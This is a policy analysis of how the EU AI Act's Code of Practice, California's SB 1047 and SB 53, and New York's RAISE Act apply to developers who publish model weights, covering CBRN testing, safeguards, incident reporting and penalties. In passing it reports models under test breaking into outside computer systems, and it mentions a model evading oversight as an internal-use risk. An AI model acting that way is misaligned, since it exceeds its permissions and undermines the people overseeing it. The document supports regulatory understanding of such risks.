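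A company that trains a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, signs the AI Office's Code and plans to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 must examine the model's CBRN risk, even if it built the model for writing software. The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The provider begins by writing scenarios for how the harm might happen. In an obvious one for an open-weight model, a small group with some laboratory training downloads the weights, removes the model's refusals and asks for help growing a pathogen. The provider then gathers background evidence, such as past incidents, expert interviews and what competing models can do.

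Next, the provider tests the model. The Code requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as the people in the scenario could. If those people have the weights and can fine-tune them, the testers should fine-tune too. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most risks. Its examples of suitable methods include "human uplift studies", which measure how much better people do with the model than without it, but a signatory may choose other methods.

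Outside experts must normally run tests as well. If the provider looks for qualified evaluators early and finds none, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The company then models how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". A label may be the more honest choice because there is so little data on attacks of this kind.

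To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares the results with tiers it set in advance. For CBRN it must define these tiers by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company might set one tier at answering graduate-level virology questions and a higher one at guiding a novice through growing a virus. The Code leaves much of the decision about where to set the tiers to the company's judgement. The company must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements and the chance that someone bypasses its safeguards.

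If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not release the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. In this respect the Code is closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to the transparency law that replaced it. But under the Code the company sets its own standard and must justify it to the AI Office, whereas under SB 1047 the state and the courts would have applied a standard set by statute.

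Safeguards must withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and suit the way the company distributes the model. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users before publishing the weights. Since the developer of an open model can't monitor downloaded copies, it has to rely much more on what it does before release.

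The company sets all this out in a Model Report, with its reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and random samples from its tests. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model reaches the market, but does not have to approve it. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version with its main reasons. This delay is fairly harmless for a closed model, because the company can change or withdraw it if the office objects, but if the weights are published, thousands of people could have copies before the office reads the test results.

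After release, the company must keep looking for signs of harm. If the model's involvement has led to a death, the company must file an initial incident report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. For serious injury, the deadline is 15 days. An open developer may never learn of its model's involvement, since it has no record of what people ask. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, and to make it easier for users and downstream companies to report incidents.

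### Where does the Code make allowances for open weights?

The clearest allowance concerns security. A signatory must protect a model's weights against theft only until it publishes or securely deletes them. Until then, the protection should stop at least a hostile group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Guarding weights that anyone can download would be pointless, but protection matters in the months before release, when the company may not have finished its tests or added any safeguards.

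Open releases also reduce the security duties of other companies. This part of the Code does not require a signatory to protect a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with public weights, since a thief would have little reason to steal it. But the Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. If a closed model is worse than the best open model at nearly everything but better at virology, the exemption arguably applies, although it probably should not.

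Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this. But evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, so a company that publishes only its refusal-trained version would still need to give them the less restricted one, perhaps under supervision.

The rule on "similarly safe or safer" models applies to developers of both open and closed models. A model that matches a safe reference model, by the comparison described earlier, does not need outside evaluators for the risk in question. If it qualifies for every risk, its developer can also stop sending the AI Office six-monthly updates and need not publish a summary of its report.

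Open developers may find this rule hard to use if the reference model is closed. Even if the two models score the same on every biology test, the closed one might run behind a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Under the Code, the comparison must consider any known difference in safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and the missing filter is such a difference. It must also consider new risk scenarios, such as strangers retraining a downloaded copy. The obvious reference is therefore an earlier open-weight model. If another company made that model, the published weights help but are not sufficient, because the signatory needs all the information required to assess it in full.

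A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone shows that it is more dangerous than its developer believed. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete all the steps it had skipped. A company with a closed model could restrict access in the meantime, but an open developer might learn from the late assessment that it should not have published its model. Relying on a reference model is therefore riskier for open models than for closed ones.

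### Enforcement and signatories in late 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small laboratory that gives its models away can still face a serious penalty.

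Providers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is probably the best-known open-weight example. It fails the licence test, and it also fails the compute test because Meta reported training it with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the digital omnibus, but it did not change the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold or the open-source exemption. The Commission's official copies of Articles 51, 52 and 53, which include changes up to July 27, 2026, mark no amendments, and the wording of Article 55 is also unchanged.

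The Commission has so far preferred dialogue to formal enforcement. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Limited staffing may leave it little alternative. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff, whereas the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit.

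The first known formal step came within a month. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed on August 29 that the AI Office had sent information requests to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests concerned systemic risk and followed a summer in which models under test had broken into outside computer systems. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement. The Commission has not published the full list of recipients, but with more than 30, it probably includes some that publish weights. The requests reportedly focused on hacking and loss of control rather than weapons. It is unclear whether the Commission has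 designated any open model under Annex XIII.

Those incidents raised the question, important for open weights, of whether the Act applies to a model before its release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is when evaluating an open-weight model would do the most good. But as Huxiu points out, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider could therefore argue that it has no obligations until it publishes the model. Under the guidelines, however, a model's life starts with the main training run, and providers are expected to assess risk from then on. The Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

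Outsiders play only a limited role in enforcement. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened just before the new powers took effect, is for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. A biosecurity researcher who found that an open model gave dangerous advice could not use the channel unless she ran such a company, but she could still informally alert the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel.

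The code's signatories include some companies that publish weights, but several of the largest open-weight developers are missing. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral AI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, all of which have released open-weight models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The Commission's list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

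Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 if their models have systemic risk. The European Commission expects them to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. But Article 55 does not mention CBRN, set a test or require capability tiers. If a non-signatory publishes a very capable model after a thin assessment of weapons risk, the AI Office would have to show that the assessment was inadequate under the Act's general wording, probably after the weights had spread.

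## How would California's SB 1047 have treated open-weight developers?

California's SB 1047 had no open-source exemption. A company that planned to release the weights of a very large model would have had the same duties as one that planned to keep them private. The legislature passed the bill four weeks after the EU AI Act came into force, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, so it never took effect.

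### Which models did it cover?

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated this cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

No open-weight model then available met this test. State senator Scott Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that none of the models released by July 2024 had used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. Because computing tends to get cheaper, a developer could eventually have used well over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without spending enough to be covered.

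### What would a developer have had to do?

Suppose a company planned to spend $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and then to publish the weights. Before training began, SB 1047 would have required the company to protect the model against theft and tampering, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol would have had to explain how the company would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and how it would test for that risk. The company would also have had to publish a redacted copy and let the state's Attorney General see the full version on request.

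The bill's testing rules would have mattered a great deal for open-weight developers. A developer's safety protocol would have had to describe how its tests assessed the risk from later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A developer that tested only the version of its model trained to refuse harmful requests would not have complied.

Before release, the company then had to:

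- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm
- keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them
- take reasonable care to implement safeguards against such harm
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model

The tracing duty would have applied only "to the extent reasonably possible". An open-weight developer might not be able to trace much, since it has no logs of how people use their copies of the model.

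Even a company that had done all this could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill did not define "unreasonable risk". A supporters' guide, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, calls it "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This definition is circular, but negligence law has long relied on a similar standard, which courts apply by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it.

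The bill gave courts more guidance on judging "reasonable care", including a factor that compared the developer's protocol with those of developers of comparably powerful models. This could have counted against open developers, because a closed competitor can filter every request on its servers. An open developer would have had to persuade the court that other precautions, such as removing hazardous material from the training data, made up for the missing filter.

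From 2026, the company would also have needed a yearly outside audit. It would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance with the results of its risk assessment, but the first statement would not have been due until 30 days after release. The weights could have spread before the state saw those results, as with late reports under the EU Code.

The Attorney General could have asked a court to block a dangerous release, but could have sought fines for breaking these rules only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones ($15 million and $45 million for this company), and a court could also have awarded damages. The bill would have voided contract terms that waived this liability or shifted it to users,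 so the usual liability disclaimer in open-source licences would have been no defence.

### Which duties would have continued after publication?

SB 1047's treatment of open-weight developers would have depended on whether the duty was limited to models the developer controlled. The bill counted even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a "covered model derivative", so a downloaded copy would have been a derivative outside the developer's control.

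| Duty | Did it extend to copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity protections | No |
| Ability to carry out a full shutdown | No |
| Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours | Apparently not |
| Testing for risks from modified copies | Yes |
| Reasonable care to implement safeguards | Yes |
| Reasonable care to make harm traceable | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
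| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes |

The shutdown rule was thus less strict for open developers than for closed ones. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, called this a special exemption in *Guide to SB 1047* and pointed out that it did not address the danger from copies already in circulation.

The safeguard duty and the release ban had no such limit. Both applied before publication, but the developer had to consider what other people might later do with their copies. For example, a company's testers might spend $1,000 on fine-tuning and find that the model then coaches novices through growing a dangerous virus. The remaining risk might well be reasonable if the company kept the model on its own servers, blocked questions about pathogens and did not let customers fine-tune it, but it might not be if the company published the weights. The bill could therefore have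 allowed a closed release and forbidden an open release of the same model, even though it did not treat open models as a separate category.

### Who would have been responsible for a modified model?

Under the bill, a person who fine-tuned a covered model had the duties of a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The fine-tuned version then counted as a new covered model.

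The original developer would still have had to account for expensive modifications, because its protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model that could cause a critical harm.

Cheap modifications were more important for weapons risk, but the bill's list of derivatives left them out. The enrolled bill, the version sent to the governor, counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning both used no more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

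At a price of $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, where 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs exactly $100 million, the result would have been:

| Cost of fine-tuning | Status of the fine-tuned copy, read literally |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | In neither category |
| More than $10 million but less than $30 million | Derivative; original developer responsible |
| $30 million or more | New covered model; modifier responsible |

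If the price of computing had fallen by two-thirds, 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have cost $10 million and the middle row would have disappeared. A fine-tuned copy could then have been a derivative only if the agency raised the compute threshold.

The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, reproduces an earlier definition of a derivative that had no dollar figure and so included every fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold. The $10 million figure came in August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the figure would ensure that people doing smaller fine-tuning runs never had obligations. The drafters could have achieved this by adding the figure only to the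 definition of a covered model, but they also added it to the definition of a derivative. Supporters kept reading the bill as though the definition of a derivative had not changed, and thezvi told readers that the original developer remained responsible for cheaper fine-tunes.

Read literally, the bill would have made a developer responsible for a stranger's $15 million modification of its model but not for a $500 one. A court would probably have avoided this result, because it is hard to defend and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. The state could also have argued that the original model "materially enabled" any harm the cheaper copy caused. The testing duty covered fine-tuning regardless of cost.

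Even without the gap, it was doubtful that developers could comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the original developer was responsible for fine-tuning that used up to almost a third of the original compute, and wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and compared this with a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4, which is 65 million times as many.

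### How did the bill change for open developers?

The first versions of the bill offered open and closed developers the same exemption, which depended on weapons capability. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, describes a "positive safety determination" that freed a developer from most of the bill's duties. A developer could make one if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability". This meant an ability to enable harms such as a mass-casualty CBRN attack in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model.

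The bill's test would have been hard for an open-weight model to pass, because a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argued that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

By June 5, the drafters had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and softened the standard. That day's version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to have only "reasonable assurance", which under the bill did not mean certainty. A developer could also qualify by showing that its model would be no more capable generally than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities.

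Two weeks later the Assembly committee removed the exemption. It accepted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that developers had to judge a model before training it, when there was nothing to test. The complaint was only partly right, since the June 5 text also let a developer follow the full rules during training, test the finished model and claim the exemption then. The committee's more basic reason was that the bill treated all models above the threshold as inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. As a result, the developer of a harmless open model above the threshold would have had to write a protocol and pay for audits like any other covered developer.

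Other changes helped open-weight developers. The early text also covered models that performed as well as those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which could have included smaller, more efficient ones. The June 5 version dropped that test and added the $100 million minimum. It also treated a fine-tuned model as a separate model if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The committee replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which anyone fine-tuning a model could check without knowing how much compute the original developer had used.

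In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and required that a developer's conduct "materially" enable the harm. According to thezvi, the AI company Anthropic had proposed many of that month's amendments. The final text did not define open-source models, and mentioned the open-source community only to give it one of nine seats on a supervisory board and a say in new regulations.

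A June amendment closed a loophole that could have let developers avoid most of the bill's duties. Those duties had applied only to "nonderivative" models, and a copy counted as a derivative even if the developer had made it. The committee noticed that a company could have trained a model, copied it to different hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt.

### What did open-source developers object to?

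The shutdown rule caused the most alarm. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) had already said in May that the duty ended when the model left the developer's possession. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) found that the July text applied this limit only to *derivatives*, not to covered models themselves. The final text settled the point by extending the limit to covered models.

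Responsibility for misuse by strangers was a harder problem. In a joint letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open models, compared these models to a word processor. They argued that a word processor's developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and that controlling what users do would violate users' privacy. They particularly objected to having to specify in advance which tests would provide reasonable assurance about other people's modified versions.

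The August amendments addressed some of these objections. A developer no longer had to specify its exact tests before training, and had to take reasonable care rather than give an assurance about the outcome. The word processor analogy was also weak for weapons, because a word processor doesn't make a criminal any more able to write a ransom note, whereas the bill concerned models that materially helped someone cause mass casualties.

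Wiener also argued that the bill created little new liability, since people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer for negligence. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts with users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is true, but it would hardly matter after a weapons attack, because the victims would be suing over deaths and injuries and would have no contract with the developer.

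Many critics worried more about how large companies would respond than about the duties themselves. Start-ups told Bloomberg Law (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*) that companies like Meta might stop publishing models to reduce their liability, leaving nothing for businesses that couldn't afford to train their own. Lofgren predicted the same. A company that gives a model away earns little from it directly, so even a small chance of a very large damages award could persuade it to stop.

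Researchers raised a related concern in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which warned of a gradual "phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The letter added that research on how models work and how to make them safer had relied heavily on open models.

Wiener denied that the bill banned open source and said that almost all open developers would face no requirements. He was right about the models of 2024. He said that developers of future models with dangerous capabilities would have to install reasonable safeguards, but he didn't say which safeguards would still work once a user had the weights. If none did, the bill would have stopped open releases of the models it was designed to regulate, which is a defensible policy but still a restriction on open source.

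Lofgren also questioned whether there was enough evidence to justify the bill. She cited the federal agency NTIA's advice that July to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. Wiener agreed that existing models lacked these capabilities and said the next generation probably would too, but he wanted the testing rules in place before models gained them.

Mozilla remained opposed after the August amendments, objecting in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the state didn't have to update the bill's compute thresholds as AI proved safe. The final text did require yearly updates based on technological developments and scientific literature, but it didn't require the state to raise the thresholds.

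### Why did Newsom veto it?

The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate 29 to 9. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention open-source models or CBRN weapons. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and size rather than by risk. He warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so.

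He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wrote that any such law should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

These objections would lead to different laws. A law covering small, specialised models would apply to many more developers than SB 1047, including far more open-weight ones. A law based on the setting in which people use a model would do little about weapons, since the dangerous use may happen on a private computer that no regulator knows about.

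Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not ban the release of models.

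## What do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require of open-weight developers?

Neither law exempts developers who publish their weights. A company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has the same duties whether or not it releases the weights. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing CBRN and other catastrophic risks and summarise what their assessments found. Neither law forbids a company from releasing a dangerous model unless the company's own published plan rules it out.

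Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (DWT, 2025), exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The final version of New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53's wording, so the two states treat open releases nearly the same way.

### How the texts cover an open release

Under both acts, deploying a frontier model means making it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Uploading weights to a public repository plainly qualifies. The words "modification" and "copying" describe an open release better than API access.

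The definition of deployment excludes sharing a model primarily for development or evaluation. A company can therefore send weights to an outside biosecurity laboratory for testing without deploying the model. But a developer might call a much wider distribution a research release. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was circulating publicly. That model was far too small for either law to cover. If the same thing happened to a frontier model, the developer could argue that it had never deployed the model, even though anyone could run it.

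Both laws add up the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes. If a company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to improve it, only the second release is a frontier model. Neither text mentions the compute used to generate training data, which the EU guidelines count in some cases.

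Neither law has anything like SB 1047's shutdown duty. The security section of a large developer's plan covers only "unreleased" weights, so it no longer applies to an open model once its weights are published.

The incident rules fit open weights less well. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. Suppose a man downloads an open frontier model, removes its refusals and uses its advice to make a poison that kills four people. If the licence allows any modification, as Apache 2.0 does, his changes were authorised and the developer apparently has nothing to report. If he had stolen a closed model's weights and done the same, its developer would have had to report the deaths.

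A licence that forbids weapons work might change the answer, because his modification would then arguably be unauthorised. A developer that includes such a clause may therefore have a wider reporting duty than one that doesn't.

Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised is also an incident, regardless of authorisation. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count if the attackers had expert-level help from a downloaded copy of the model. However, the developer would first have to find out about the incident, which is as hard as under the EU Code.

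Members of the public can also report incidents, whereas the EU's complaints channel is only for companies that build on someone else's model. But a researcher who shows that an open model gives dangerous advice about pathogens has no incident to report, because nobody has yet been harmed. SB 53's definition of an incident was broader until a late amendment, listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

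### What each tier of developer owes

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about the model at release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, CBRN included | No | Yes |
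| Summarise risk assessments and their results at release | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face the act's civil penalties | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report contains seven facts, none of them about weapons: the developer's website, contact details for the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. For an open model, the restrictions will mostly be the licence terms. A model card, the summary that developers usually publish alongside a model, is enough if it includes these facts, but the report must appear on the developer's own website, so a card posted only on a repository such as Hugging Face might not comply.

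A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors, earns $40 million in its first year of sales and trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be in the lower tier under both laws, because they count revenue but not investment. It could publish the weights with a page listing the seven facts, without ever testing the model on pathogens.

The revenue test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year and includes affiliates. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 will not have the fuller duties until January 2028, and it could publish several models before then.

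According to the Assembly committee, California's legislators raised this threshold from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns, and the Act's findings mention sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier". That reason does not fit the start-up very well, because its training run cost $300 million at the price of $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP used earlier, and a serious set of weapons tests would probably have cost a small fraction of that.

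Apart from incident reporting, the only lower-tier duty that relates to weapons is the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A start-up that never tests its model can comply by saying nothing, while one that tests it and publishes an unreasonably optimistic summary could break the law. However, both acts excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The penalty clauses in both acts name only large frontier developers, so it is also unclear what happens to a smaller developer that ignores its duties. In California, the Attorney General might be able to use the state's unfair-competition law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

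SB 53 also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers of any size. These provisions cover more models than the rest of the Act because, in AGORA's copy, they refer to risks from a developer's *foundation* models, with no compute threshold. If a safety employee at a frontier developer reasonably believes that one of its small open models poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, she can tell the Attorney General, and the company may not punish her, even if the transparency rules do not cover that model. But the protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a start-up with no duty to assess risks might not have any such employees. New York's act has no equivalent protection.

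### The developer writes its own standard

Both laws require a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it reviews all this before deploying a model. In California, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

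For an open-weight developer, the framework can work like a self-imposed release ban. If it rules out publishing any model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, publishing one is illegal. Without that commitment, the release is lawful as long as the company discloses its assessment.

A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish and explain a material change. It could therefore apparently relax a threshold, publish the weights the next day and give its reasons weeks later. The transparency report limits this somewhat, because it must summarise the risk assessments and their results. But the report can come out at the same time as the weights, and the company may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, probably including descriptions of weapons tests.

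SB 53 does not require the company to show anyone its weapons assessment before release. Large developers do send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from their *internal* use of models. This summary might alert officials to an open model months before publication, but it covers dangers inside the company, such as a model evading oversight, rather than what outsiders could do with the weights.

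### Is disclosure enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticised this approach in late 2025 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. ARI called the Act a good first step on transparency but objected that companies can promise as little as they like. A company would comply even if it wrote, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI also pointed out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. It quoted Newsom's own view that the law "does a little, not enough", and wanted independent verification, minimum standards, and powers for agencies to update the rules and respond to emergencies.

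According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, and the bill's maximum penalty was once $10 million.

The case for disclosure is that no legislature can say with confidence which tests predict a real attack or which safeguards will survive fine-tuning, so writing either into a statute could lock in a poor method for years. If every large company has to explain its methods, regulators and researchers can compare them and find out which ones work. The Act's findings reflect this aim, calling for a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and stating that companies' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. The committee similarly describes transparency as the bill's way of ensuring safety. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial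 intelligence industry* (2025) adds a more commercial reason, presenting the law as guardrails that still leave room for innovation.

This argument is fairly persuasive for closed models, whose developers can correct a badly chosen threshold after release. An open-weight developer can correct the threshold only for its next model, so it has a much greater need for a minimum standard from the start. ARI's proposed emergency powers would help less once copies were circulating.

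Developers' claims about open models are easier to verify. ARI warned that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to catch companies that break their promises. But anyone with enough hardware can download an open model, fine-tune it and compare the results with the developer's published summary. If the developer claims in the summary that the model cannot help with virology and outside testers find that it can, the state has evidence for a case about a misleading statement. Outsiders still can't see which tests the company ran before release, or whether it followed its own procedure.

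### How New York moved from a ban to disclosure

New York's legislators first passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), banned large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place, keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and send a redacted copy of their safety protocol to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division.

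Like SB 1047, this text could have prevented an open release while allowing a closed one, and it required tests of whether people could misuse or modify the model. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Proving that a release created an unreasonable risk would still have been difficult, because the definition of critical harm contained the demanding "probable consequence" test for attacks by other people.

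The June text also defined a large developer by its spending, as anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. In the New York State Senate's official copy, a frontier model was one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and over $100 million to train, or a distilled version of one that was expensive enough. The start-up with $40 million in sales and a $300 million training run would have had every duty in the Act, whereas under the final text it only has to publish seven facts.

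The June text also required developers to report more kinds of incident. These included malicious use of a model's weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody died. The June text would probably have required a report about the poisoner who killed four people with a modified copy, but the final text does not.

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, members introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The June text was written to take effect 90 days after her first signature, so it may have been in force from March 19 until the amendment replaced it eight days later and moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

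DWT says Hochul amended the bill to address its lack of specificity, aligning it with California's law. The amendment removed most of what would have constrained an open release, including the ban, the duty to install safeguards and the explicit power to seek an injunction. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%.

### What still differs between the two states

| | California SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
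|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept federal incident-reporting standards as a substitute | General power to implement the act, including extra reporting or publication duties |
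| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement, renew it at least every two years and share the office's costs |
| Academic exemption | None | New York colleges and universities doing academic research, and the state's Empire AI consortium |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

Both states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

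New York's shorter general deadline is likely to cause an open-weight developer more trouble at the end of an investigation than at the start, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the police find a downloaded model on a suspect's laptop, it could take weeks to establish whether the model helped and which developer originally made it.

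The rulemaking power could matter much more. The New York State Senate's final text lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and it mentions having companies send their frameworks to the office. For open weights, the most useful rule would require large developers to submit their CBRN assessments some weeks before publishing the weights. The office could reasonably describe that as a reporting requirement. It probably could not restore the June ban by regulation, because legislators had just removed it.

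New York's wording is also slightly stricter about the framework. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a vague framework would be harder to defend in New York.

The academic exemption has little effect now because few universities could pay for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of compute. It could matter if a shared project such as Empire AI, a publicly supported computing consortium for New York's research institutions, published the weights of a very large model. In California, a wealthy private university that did the same might count as a large frontier developer, since several take in far more than $500 million a year.

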